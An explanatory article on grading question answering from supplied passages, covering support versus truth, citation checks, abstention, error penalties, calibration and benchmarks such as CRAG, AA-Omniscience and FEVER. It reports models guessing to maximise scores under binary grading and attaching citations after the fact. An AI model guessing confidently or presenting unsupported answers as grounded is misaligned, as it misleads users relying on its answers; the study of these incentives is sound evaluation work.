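# Scoring question answering from supplied passages: unsupported answers, citations and abstention

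## What is being scored: answers, passages, citations and abstentions

In question answering from supplied passages, a language model receives a question and a few pieces of text and must answer from those texts alone. This is the last step of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), after a search system has fetched documents that look relevant. It also happens without search, when a user pastes a contract or a report into the prompt and asks about it. In both cases, the model should cite the passages that support each part of its answer, and should decline when the passages do not contain an answer. Scoring therefore has to check more than whether the answer is correct, because a correct answer can have no basis in the passages or cite the wrong one, and giving any answer is a mistake when the passages contain none.

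### From question to cited answer

*Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) defines the task formally. The input is a question *q* and a set of documents *D*. The output is a series of statements, each with citations to documents in *D*. If *D* does not contain enough information to answer *q*, the right output is a refusal with no claims or citations.

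A statement is usually one sentence. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) split responses at sentence boundaries and, when the answer is a list, count each item as a statement. Their systems also had to find the passages in collections of millions. Song and colleagues instead fix the passages in advance, so that a poor search engine cannot lower the model's score. In this setting, the supplied passages are the texts the model receives with the question and the only evidence it should use.

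Take an invented case about two bridges. A model receives three passages:

1. The Orrin Bridge opened in 1931, and engineers widened it in 1958.
2. Ada Lund designed the Tessel Bridge, which opened in 1934.
3. Ferries on the Orrin stopped in 1940.

Question A is "When did the Orrin Bridge open?", and Passage 1 contains the year. Question B is "Who designed the Orrin Bridge?" In this example, the designer was Karl Brandt, but no passage names him.

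Three possible responses to Question A are "1931 [1]", "1931 [1][2]" and "1931 [2]", where the bracketed numbers are citations. A model might answer Question B with "Karl Brandt [2]", which is true but is an answer from memory, meaning one the model learned in training. It might instead answer "Ada Lund [2]", which is false and comes from the sentence about the wrong bridge, or reply "the passages do not say".

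### Supported and correct

A statement is supported if the supplied passages entail it, whether or not it is true. One text entails another if a person who read the first would conclude that the second is most likely true. The reverse need not hold. Passage 1 entails that the Orrin Bridge opened before 1940, but a reader who knew only that fact could not infer what Passage 1 says.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a test that annotators can apply. Given a source P and a sentence s, they ask whether a hearer would agree to "According to P, s". The sentence must first be complete. In the paper's example, an annotator can judge the reply "he was 25 years old" only after expanding it into a sentence about George Harrison's age when his first solo album came out. The answer "Ada Lund" must likewise be expanded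 to "Ada Lund designed the Orrin Bridge", which Passage 2 does not entail. A grader that only searched for the name would pass the answer, because the name appears in Passage 2.

A grader labels a response as correct, wrong, supported or abstaining, and can be a person, a fixed rule or another model. Gao and colleagues used a model trained on examples of entailment, which takes the cited passages and a statement and returns 1 if the passages entail the statement and 0 if they don't. Other tests use a general-purpose language model with a grading prompt. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) combines the judgements of several such models to limit the bias of any one.

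A statement is correct if it is true. Truth and support vary independently, so a response can fall into any of four cells:

| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the supplied passages | "1931 [1]" | "1931 [1]", if Passage 1 misprints the year and the bridge really opened in 1932 |
| Not supported by the supplied passages | "Karl Brandt [2]" | "Ada Lund [2]" |

In the misprint case the model has done its task, and the error is in the passage. Rashkin and colleagues explicitly avoid judging whether a statement is factual and leave the quality of the source to a separate measure. That may not be enough in law, where an answer grounded in the retrieved text can still reach the wrong legal conclusion. For this reason, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) labels each response first as attempted or abstained,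 then for support, then for correctness. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026) uses "faithful but wrong" differently, for a model that misreads a passage it did use. By the entailment test, such an answer is unsupported.

An entailment grader gives "Karl Brandt" and "Ada Lund" the same result, since the passages entail neither. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) make this point formally in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, which studies questions without passages, where the only evidence is a short reference answer R. Under a faithfulness rule, an answer fails if it contains any claim that R does not entail. Under a factual-correctness rule, it fails only if R contradicts one of its claims or if one of its specific claims is false. A true detail that R omits therefore fails the first test but passes the second. The same argument applies to passages, and the faithfulness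 rule fits a task that confines the model to them.

Real systems produce true answers without support. In *PageRecall*, Chauhan (2026) built a system that answers questions about machine-learning papers and cites the pages it relied on, then had a model check each answer against the cited pages alone. Of 41 multiple-choice answers, 25 were supported, and 22 of those were right. Of the 16 unsupported answers, 15 were right. Support did not predict correctness in this sample, but the sample is small, the checker was the same model that wrote the answers, and multiple choice leaves room for guessing. The check also counts an answer with a misplaced citation as unsupported. In a larger study, *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the leading models of the time gave correct answers 35 to 62 percent of the time when the passages did not contain enough information to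 answer.

Scoring an answer as "correct" is complicated because graders rarely have access to the truth. They compare the response with a reference answer, and a good response may differ from it. In *SAGE-QA*, Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) took 888 answers by Claude Opus 4.6 that did not match the reference wording and had another model judge them twice. Shown only the passage and the question, the judge accepted 846 as supported and complete. Shown only the reference answers, it accepted 315 as equivalent in meaning. Most of the rest overlapped with the reference but added or left out something that mattered. Because one judge made both sets of decisions, the results do not establish which answers were good, but they do show how much a verdict of "wrong" can depend on what the grader is shown.

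Showing that a passage supports an answer also doesn't show how the model arrived at that answer. A model could give 1931 as the Orrin Bridge's opening year from its training, and only then attach Passage 1. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*.

### Answerable questions, abstention and calibration

A question is answerable if the supplied passages contain enough information to answer it. Question A is answerable, but Question B is not, even if many people know who built the bridge. Researchers have defined answerability more precisely in two ways, which give different results when a passage is wrong. Joren and colleagues count the passages as sufficient if a plausible answer follows from them, and deliberately allow that answer to be incorrect. Song and colleagues require the passages to entail at least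 one claim in the reference answer.

Suppose again that Passage 1 misprints the year. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, Question A is still answerable and "1931 [1]" is the right response. Song and colleagues' rule makes the question unanswerable, so the model should decline, even though nothing in the passages reveals the misprint. That rule is easy to automate and does little harm when the passages are reliable, but Joren and colleagues' definition better suits a task in which the passages are the only evidence.

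An abstention is a response that declines to answer because the evidence or the model's confidence is insufficient. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention, distinguishes three grounds for declining: the query may be impossible to answer, the model may lack confidence, or an answer may conflict with human values. Refusals on the last ground, such as declining to help with a weapon, do not count as abstentions here. Declining an answerable question is a false abstention, and answering an unanswerable one is a missed abstention. A test has to report the rates of both because, as *Teaching Nemotron Greek* points out, a model can do well on one rate by always refusing and on the other by never refusing.

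A model is calibrated when the probability it attaches to an answer reflects the true likelihood that the answer is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) gives this standard requirement. If a calibrated model gives a hundred answers at 80 percent confidence, about eighty are right.

Good abstention does not necessarily show that a model is well calibrated, though it is often read that way. The reply "the passages do not say" is right for Question B, but a model that declines nearly everything would also give it. Only the model's behaviour on Question A, and on many questions like it, can show whether it does this. Moreover, even perfect calibration about the truth would not by itself produce the right abstentions. A model may be almost certain, and rightly so, that Karl Brandt designed the Orrin Bridge, but it should still abstain, because what matters is whether the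 passages contain the answer.

### The bridge answers under plain accuracy

Plain accuracy gives 1 to a response that contains the true answer and 0 to anything else. Applied to the bridge example, it yields these marks:

| Response | Question | True? | Do the supplied passages support it? | Do its cited passages support it? | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1931 [1]" | A | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
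| "1931 [1][2]" | A | yes | yes | yes, though Passage 2 adds nothing | 1 |
| "1931 [2]" | A | yes | yes | no | 1 |
| "Karl Brandt [2]" | B | yes | no | no | 1 |
| "Ada Lund [2]" | B | no | no | no | 0 |
| "the passages do not say" | B | gives no answer | – | – | 0 |

The three "1931" answers earn the same mark, although one carries a useless citation and another cites only a passage about a different bridge. The answer from memory earns full credit. The abstention, the only right response to Question B, earns no more than the false answer. A model that replied "1931 [2]" and "Karl Brandt [2]" would score two out of two, even though neither citation supports its answer. If it instead replied "1931 [1]" and declined Question B, it would score one out of two despite doing everything the task asks.

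The test Chauhan used gave a blank and a wrong answer the same mark, so withdrawing the 16 unsupported multiple-choice answers would have lost 15 correct ones and gained nothing for the wrong one. Accuracy would have dropped from 90.2 to 53.7 percent. Chauhan therefore left the answers in and used the check only for reporting.

Penalizing wrong answers so that they score lower than abstentions would distinguish "Ada Lund" from "the passages do not say". "Karl Brandt" would still get full marks because it is true, so the score also needs to test whether the passages support the answer. Citations need separate measures. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages together support, and citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support.

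### How the scores developed

Scoring of this kind grew out of reading-comprehension tests. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, released SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 unanswerable questions, written to look answerable, to an existing set about Wikipedia paragraphs. On those questions an abstention scored 1 and anything else 0. A program that always abstained reached 48.9 on the test's word-overlap measure, against 66.3 for the best system and 89.5 for people. Scores have since risen a great deal. Sekharan and colleagues report exact matches on 85 to 87 percent of questions for two frontier models without special training, and on 94 percent for a tuned open model. SQuAD 2.0 doesn't need citations because it supplies only one paragraph per question. Citations came in with ALCE, a benchmark that Gao and colleagues published in 2023, which scored citation quality separately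 from correctness but did not measure abstention. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, counted 28 papers on text generation with evidence in 2023 and 96 in 2024. In 2024 Song and colleagues proposed the Trust-Score, which averages separate scores for answers, citations and refusals. Some of the tests of 2026 are stricter. *LitTraceQA* (2026), the benchmark behind Chauhan's system, includes a joint criterion that a response meets only if the paper, the evidence and the answer are all correct. *GRACE* (2026) marks a model wrong if it lacks the evidence and does not say so, even when its guess is right, so "Karl Brandt [2]" would score nothing.

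## The penalty for a wrong answer and the confidence it demands

A deduction for wrong answers ranks them below abstentions, and its size determines how high an answer's chance of being correct must be before it is worth giving.

### From penalty to threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the error penalty. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − L(1 − p). This is above 0, the score for abstaining, only if p is above the correctness threshold, t = L/(1 + L). With L = 4, one wrong answer cancels four correct ones, so a model should expect to gain from answering only if its answer is more than 80% likely to be correct.

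| Error penalty L | Correctness threshold t | Expected score of an answer that is 80 percent likely to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1 |

The widely read preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a different penalty for one of these rows, 2 instead of 3 at t = 0.75. This is a misprint, since the paper's own formula, L = t/(1 − t), gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds. The version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), has the correct value.

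A test can get the same effect by giving credit for abstentions instead of deducting points for errors. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0, then answering has an expected score of p and beats abstaining when p > t, as before. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t converts this scale into the earlier one. The correct answer stays at 1, the abstention becomes 0, and the wrong answer becomes −t/(1 − t), which is −L. So a test that gives 75 percent credit for "I don't know" ranks models in the same order as one that deducts 3 points for an error, provided the models respond in the same way to both.

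C. K. Chow derived the rule in 1970, in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, for pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, credits Chow with the threshold and claims as new only its application to benchmarks that have so far given abstentions no points.

The p in the rule is the probability that the grader will mark the answer correct. If the grader checks only truth, it will not penalize the true but unsupported answer "Karl Brandt", whatever the value of L.

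### Two models on a hundred questions

Model A answers all 100 questions and gets 80 right. Model B answers 70 and gets 66 right, so it has a selective accuracy of 94 percent at 70 percent coverage. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, A scores 80 − 20L and B scores 66 − 4L. For comparison, model C gives A's answers but withholds 30 of them at random, which leaves it with 56 right and 14 wrong on average.

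| L | Model A | Model B | Model C (random abstention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 66 | 56 |
| 1 | 60 | 62 | 42 |
| 4 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 9 | −100 | 30 | −70 |

A and B tie when 80 − 20L = 66 − 4L, which gives L = 0.875 and a threshold of 0.467. A has 14 more right answers than B and 16 more wrong ones. If the two models agree on the 70 questions that B attempts, then A is right on 14 of the 30 that B declines, or 46.7 percent, which equals the threshold at the tie. Attempting those 30 raises the score as long as the threshold is below that figure.

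A model outscores one that always abstains only when its selective accuracy is above t. A's selective accuracy equals t at L = 4, and B's does at L = 16.5. At higher penalties, even declining questions at random raises the expected score. C abstains without any information about which of A's answers are wrong, and it scores 18 points below A at L = 1 but 30 points above A at L = 9. A gain from abstaining under a heavy penalty is therefore weak evidence of calibration, unless the model also scores higher than it would by declining the same number of questions at random. B does so by a wide margin at every penalty in the table.

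### Why binary grading favours guessing

With L = 0 the threshold is also 0, so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove this in general for binary graders, which give 1 to correct responses and 0 to all others, including every abstention. The list of plausible responses is finite and at least one of them must be correct, so at least one has a probability above zero of being correct. Giving that response has a positive expected score, while abstaining always scores 0, so abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes.

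The proof depends on every question having an answer that earns credit. SQuAD 2.0 breaks that condition because it marks abstention as the correct response to its unanswerable questions. A model gains there by abstaining whenever it assigns a higher probability to the question being unanswerable than to its best answer being right. But the argument holds for the many retrieval tests in which every question has a reference answer. In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues say explicitly that the argument covers retrieval-augmented systems, which still gain by guessing when the search finds no clear answer.

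Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor one that gives far more wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues tested OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions without passages. On accuracy, o4-mini beat GPT-5-mini by 20.6 percent to 16.0, but it answered 76.8 percent of the questions incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 20.8 percent incorrectly and declined 63.2 percent. By the arithmetic above, a penalty of only about 0.08 points per error would make the two models tie, and a larger penalty would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

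The same researchers examined how common binary grading was among ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They included multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, competition mathematics, and SWE-bench, which scores software repairs and treats an admission of uncertainty like a failed repair. The exception was WildBench, where a model grades replies to real user requests out of 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so even there a bluff may outscore an honest abstention.

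Kalai and colleagues conclude that these scores help hallucination persist because developers use them to choose data, algorithms and models. The survey is good evidence that the incentive to guess exists and is widespread, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in current models comes from that incentive. It also covers only headline tests. The researchers point out that HELM, the framework behind one of the leaderboards, contains other tests in which "I don't know" is the right answer.

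### Stating the penalty in the question

Their remedy is the open rubric, a prompt that states how the test scores errors and abstentions. For L = 1, the prompt might state that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50 percent likely to be right. For L = 0, it would state that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. The 2025 preprint notes a precedent in human examinations. India's JEE, NEET and GATE and earlier versions of the American SAT have all penalized errors and told candidates so in the instructions. The researchers want to add such instructions to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, since separate hallucination tests have attracted little attention.

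When the prompt told GPT-5-mini and o4-mini to guess, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5 percent of the SimpleQA questions and overtook o4-mini, with an accuracy of 21.8 percent against 20.2 percent. Its low score on the ordinary test had reflected a reluctance to guess and was a poor measure of what it knew.

The main experiment, run in February 2026, tested whether the scoring rule would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination. With the safeguard, the model answers a question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they agree and abstains otherwise. Kalai and colleagues tried four models on all of SimpleQA, with and without the safeguard. In the open-rubric runs, they expressed each penalty as a credit for abstaining because they found that easier to understand. A small trial with penalties gave similar results. Each cell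 below shows the mean score per question without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | L = 0, not stated | L = 1, not stated | L = 0, stated | L = 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

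The safeguard lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column of scores, but raises every model's score under the open rubrics. It also helped at L = 3 and L = 9. However, the table is weaker evidence for stating penalties than it may seem. At L = 1 the safeguard also raised scores when the prompt did not mention the penalty, and for three of the four models it raised them by more than when the prompt did. The improvement at a stated L = 0 came from a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers because the prompt forbade abstaining. Stating the penalty did clearly raise scores without the safeguard at L = 1, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4.

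At L = 3 and L = 9, all four models without the safeguard had negative scores, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them. A negative score at L = 3 means that a model was right on fewer than 75 percent of the questions it chose to answer, even though it had been told that an answer was worth giving only above 75 percent confidence. At L = 9, both figures are 90 percent. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

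### One threshold or many

At L = 1, the same four models had all scored well above 0. A test with only that penalty would not have revealed their overconfidence, because a single threshold shows only whether a model's confidence is above or below it.

Suppose two models have the same set of answers, of which 80 percent are right. One model is calibrated and 80 percent confident in them, and the other is 99 percent confident. At t = 0.75 both models answer and get the same score. At t = 0.9 the calibrated model abstains and scores 0, while the overconfident one still answers and loses an average of 1 point per question.

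Let q be the confidence a model states for its answer, and let y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In statistics, a scoring rule is proper if a model that estimates its chance of being correct as p gets its best expected score by stating q = p, and strictly proper if every other q gives a worse expected score. The best-known example is the Brier penalty, (y − q)², which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The penalty for stating 80 percent is 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

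The penalty for wrong answers and the Brier penalty are closely related. At a threshold t, give the model y − t points if q > t and nothing otherwise. A correct answer then earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. Dividing both by 1 − t gives 1 and −L, so at any one threshold this is the familiar test on another scale. Now average the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The model earns points only at thresholds below q, so the average is

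∫₀^q (y − t) dt = yq − q²/2 = ½[y − (y − q)²].

The last step uses y² = y, which holds when y is 0 or 1. The result is half the difference between correctness and the Brier penalty. For the two models above, the average per question is 0.32 with a stated confidence of 80 percent and 0.30 with 99 percent. The gap between these averages is half the square of the difference between 0.99 and 0.8, so small errors in confidence lower the score very little and large ones lower it a good deal.

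Averaging with other weights produces other proper rules. Averaging the marks 1, −L and 0 directly gives high thresholds more weight, and the loss for a wrong answer then grows without limit as q approaches 1. Mark Schervish showed in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989) that proper scoring rules for yes-or-no events are in general weighted mixtures of single-threshold scores. Ehm, Gneiting, Jordan and Krüger extended this kind of result to other types of forecast in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2016). They also recommended plotting the score at every threshold, because a forecaster who does better at all of them does better under every proper rule.

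The formula includes correctness as well as calibration, and it needs both. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that always answers wrongly and always reports 0 percent confidence has no calibration error. In the averaged score, this model earns 0, the same as a model that never answers.

Such a test can work even if the language model doesn't state its confidence as a number. The 2025 preprint uses the term behavioural calibration to mean answering when the chance of being correct exceeds the stated threshold and abstaining otherwise. A tester can check for this by asking the same questions under several stated penalties and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers. The link to the Brier penalty then holds only if the model gives the same answer each time and bases its decision to answer or abstain on one stable level of confidence, which a real model may not do.

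### The penalties in use

Most published benchmarks use a single penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. One of them, *CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), supplies texts with its questions. It has 4,409 questions on finance, sports, music, films and general topics, and its simplest version gives a system up to five web pages for each. Yang, Sun and colleagues estimate that the top five pages contain the needed facts for about 69 percent of the questions. A system limited to those pages should therefore decline often, but CRAG also accepts answers from memory.

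Human graders in CRAG give 1 to a perfect answer, 0.5 to an acceptable one with minor errors, 0 to a missing answer and −1 to an incorrect one. The automatic version merges the top two grades and scores 1, 0 and −1. If a system expects its answer to be acceptable at best, with probability p, and otherwise incorrect, its expected score on the human scale is 0.5p − (1 − p), so answering scores better on average than abstaining only when p is above two-thirds. On the automatic scale, the threshold for the same answer is one-half. System errors and requests for clarification also count as missing, so a score of 0 does not always indicate a deliberate abstention.

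*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, contains 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software, and supplies no passages. Models are instructed to answer only if they are confident and are told that abstaining is better than being wrong. The score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, as a percentage of all questions. Partly correct answers and abstentions count as 0. Only three of the 36 models in the first round scored above 0, so a program that always abstained would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, although Grok 4 and GPT-5 had higher accuracy.

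Scores have risen sharply since then. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67. Its accuracy of 79 percent implies that it answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly. At L = 9, the penalty that suits a user who needs 90 percent reliability, the same answers would score about −29, which is lower than the zero it would get by abstaining on every question.

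The way a benchmark's questions are selected affects what a score of 0 means. Jackson and colleagues tried their questions on leading models and used the results to keep the set hard. Suppose a model is right on 80 percent of the questions about which it is 80 percent sure. If the testers then remove questions that models tend to get right, it will be right on fewer than 80 percent of those that remain, and it will look overconfident. Version 1.1 of their benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. SimpleQA has the same weakness, since its creators looked for questions that GPT-4 got wrong. The negative scores on both tests probably overstate how overconfident the models are on ordinary questions.

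The company's overall ranking of models uses a different formula but also gives some credit for abstention, which is a change from the leaderboards that Kalai and colleagues surveyed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10 percent of that ranking, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up 5 percent. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. A program that always abstained would have a perfect rate of 0.

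This formula can also penalize a correct answer. Suppose a model gets roughly Claude Fable 5.2's results on 100 questions, with 79 right, 12 wrong and 9 declined or partly right. Its hallucination rate is 12 out of 21, or 57 percent. If it answers one of the declined questions correctly, the rate rises to 12 out of 20, or 60 percent. The model gains 0.10 points on the accuracy component and loses 0.14 on the hallucination component, so its total falls although it has made no new mistake. Under correct minus incorrect, the same change would raise its score.

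### Who should set the penalty

The right value of L depends on how much harm an error does, which varies by use. Kalai and colleagues contrast inventing the meaning of an acronym with inventing the capacity limit of a lift. They note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but do not quantify the differences. In the preprint they considered setting penalties according to likely harm, but rejected the idea as impractical because harm depends on the question, the application and the user. They would instead state a threshold in each prompt, even an arbitrary or random one, and test whether the model adjusts to it.

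Stating the penalty makes the test fair to the model, and one model can then in principle be the best at every threshold. But the researchers acknowledge that a test without a stated penalty is closer to ordinary use, because people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. Such a test could also show whether a model can judge for itself how serious a mistake would be.

Ravikumar would leave the choice to whoever reads the results. A leaderboard would publish each model's score across a range of thresholds, and developers would look up the ranking at the threshold that fits their application. This range covers every scheme of three fixed marks in which a correct answer earns the most and an abstention earns at least as much as an error. Any such scheme can be rescaled so that a correct answer earns 1, an error 0 and an abstention some value t, and t alone determines the ranking.

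Ravikumar re-scored the published SimpleQA results of eight models from 2024 to show how much the penalty can change the ranking. OpenAI's o1-preview, with 42.7 percent right and 48.1 percent wrong, came first at L = 1 but fifth at L = 2. Claude 3 Sonnet, which got 5.7 percent right and 19.3 percent wrong and declined the rest, rose from fourth to first. A model that always abstained would have beaten all eight at both penalties.

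Claude 3 Sonnet won at L = 2 because it abstained far more often than o1-preview, not because it chose its questions well. It was right on 23 percent of the questions it answered, against 47 percent for o1-preview. Both models were below the two-thirds threshold, where each extra abstention raises the score on average. A published range of scores should therefore include the score for always abstaining, so that readers can see where a ranking starts to reward abstaining for its own sake.

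A reader also learns less about confidence from re-scoring than from a true test at many thresholds. The model's responses stay the same, so every score follows from two numbers, the shares of right and wrong answers. Averaging the scores with the weights that led to the Brier penalty gives half of right minus wrong, which is half the score at L = 1. Ravikumar recognizes this limit and proposes also collecting a confidence for each question and reporting a Brier score for the answers the model gave. That score needs to be reported with the model's coverage, because a model that answers only when it is very sure will tend to look better calibrated for that reason alone.

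When answers are drawn from a contract or a medical report, the person who will rely on them can best judge how much harm a mistake would do. A benchmark's publisher can leave the choice of the penalty L to each reader by reporting the number of right answers, wrong answers and declined questions. Testing whether the model would answer differently with the penalty stated requires a new run.

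## Penalising answers that the passages do not support

The designers of a test that checks both truth and support have to decide how to score a true but unsupported answer, such as "Karl Brandt [2]". They can give it full credit like any other true answer, give it no credit like an abstention, or penalise it so that it scores below an abstention.

### What each treatment encourages

Let p be the probability that an answer is true, s the probability that it is both true and supported, and m the points it loses if it is true but unsupported. A true and supported answer earns 1, a false one loses L and an abstention earns 0. The expected score for answering is then

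s − m(p − s) − L(1 − p),

and answering pays when this is above 0. Full credit corresponds to m = −1, which reduces the formula to p − L(1 − p), the rule for truth alone.

Suppose an answer has a 95 percent chance of being true but only a 30 percent chance of being true and supported. This might happen when a long document discusses the subject without clearly settling the question. With L = 4, the treatments compare as follows:

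| Treatment of a true but unsupported answer | m | Expected score | Value of s above which answering pays, at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | −1 | +0.75 | any |
| No credit | 0 | +0.10 | 0.20 |
| Small penalty | 1 | −0.55 | 0.575 |
| Same penalty as an error | 4 | −2.5 | 0.80 |

If correct but unsupported answers receive no credit, the model should still answer, since a 30 percent chance of gaining a point outweighs a 5 percent chance of losing four. If it were certain of the fact, it would risk nothing by answering, so any chance of support would make answering worthwhile. Withholding credit therefore does least to discourage answers from memory about well-known facts. A small deduction can change the decision. In this example, abstaining is the better choice for any deduction m above about 0.15.

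When m equals L, the terms in p cancel and leave s − L(1 − s). Answering then raises the expected score only if s is above t, so the threshold that L set for truth now applies to support. The model's confidence in the fact from its training no longer affects the decision. A value of m between 0 and L suits designers who think an unsupported truth does some harm, but less than a falsehood.

All three treatments are in use. CRAG gives full credit to a correct answer that the passages do not support, since it accepts answers from memory. GRACE and the Trust-Score give none, and the Trust-Score counts only correct claims that the passages contain.

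### A penalty in practice

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) sets m equal to L for a small group of questions. It compares three commercial systems that answer from a customer's documents with a model that has no documents. The test uses 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and one web document collected for each question. Every system received the same 1,000 documents and answered every question three times.

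For 18 of the 1,000 questions, the collected document turned out not to state the answer, but do Rosario and colleagues kept these questions and deducted 4 points for any answer, true or false. On the other 982, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and an abstention scored 0. They did not tell the systems about the scoring.

| System | Underlying model | Accuracy | Abstention | Score per question | Rate of answering the 18 |
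|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.862 | 22.2% |
| Gemini | Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.793 | 98.1% |
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.767 | 16.7% |
| No documents | GPT-5.4 | 28.6% | 16.0% | −1.933 | exempt |

The Gemini system, which had the highest accuracy, answered the 18 questions on 53 of 54 attempts, and 33 of those answers were true. The true answers would have earned 33 points with full credit but lost 132 under the penalty. That difference of 165 points is 0.055 per response over 3,000 responses. Penalizing true answers on 1.8 percent of the questions thus lowered the system's score from 0.848 to 0.793. The same penalty lowered the other two systems' scores by about 0.01 each.

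This does not change the ranking at L = 4, but it does at other penalties. At L = 1, the Gemini system would lead OpenAI's with full credit, by about 0.938 to 0.929, but the penalty puts OpenAI's ahead. At L = 9, Gemini's system drops to last of the three, when full credit would have kept it second, and Do Rosario and colleagues take that drop as evidence that never declining to answer loses more points as the penalty rises. It does lose more points, but the drop to last place depends entirely on how they marked 18 questions.

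The other 20 answers that Gemini's system gave to those questions were false. At a penalty of four points each, they would have lost more points than the 33 true answers could have earned with full credit. The ordinary error penalty alone therefore made declining to answer the better policy.

The test checks support only through those 18 questions. On the other 982, a true answer earns full marks whether or not it came from the documents. GPT-5.4 got 28.6 percent of all the questions right without any documents, so the systems may have answered many of them from memory.

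Do Rosario, Younes and Pires work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the systems, but they released their logs, and their product does not lead on the main score. The test has only 18 questions, and asking each one three times does not produce 54 independent trials. By their own count, their system and OpenAI's differ by one question, three against four, so the test cannot rank those two. The difference from Gemini's system is far too large to dismiss in the same way.

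The prompts differed too. OpenAI's and Gemini's systems were told to rely on the documents and given wording for declining, but CustomGPT.ai's platform could not accept these instructions. Its system still declined most often, so their absence probably did not give it an advantage. It answered few of the 18, but it also abstained on 289 questions that the documents did answer. In 258 of those cases, its search had returned nothing to cite. A model with no relevant passages is right to decline, so most of these abstentions look like search failures, although the score does not separate the search from the model. All three systems also ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, on models that their makers have since surpassed.

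### Credit only with evidence

Fact-checking researchers denied credit for unsupported answers well before language models routinely cited sources. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) provided 185,445 short claims to check against Wikipedia. A system had to label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and return the sentences that justified either of the first two labels. Under the FEVER score, a correct "supported" or "refuted" label earns a point only if the system also returns at least one complete set of evidence. Some claims need two sentences from different pages, so a system that finds only one of them earns no point. A correct "not enough information" label earns a point without evidence.

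Their first system labelled 50.91 percent of the test claims correctly but had a FEVER score of only 31.87. The correct label for a third of the claims was "not enough information", so a program that always chose that label would have scored higher, at 33.33. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes the competition that followed. The winner labelled 68.21 percent of the claims correctly and scored 64.21, so only about four points of its accuracy came from correct labels without complete evidence.

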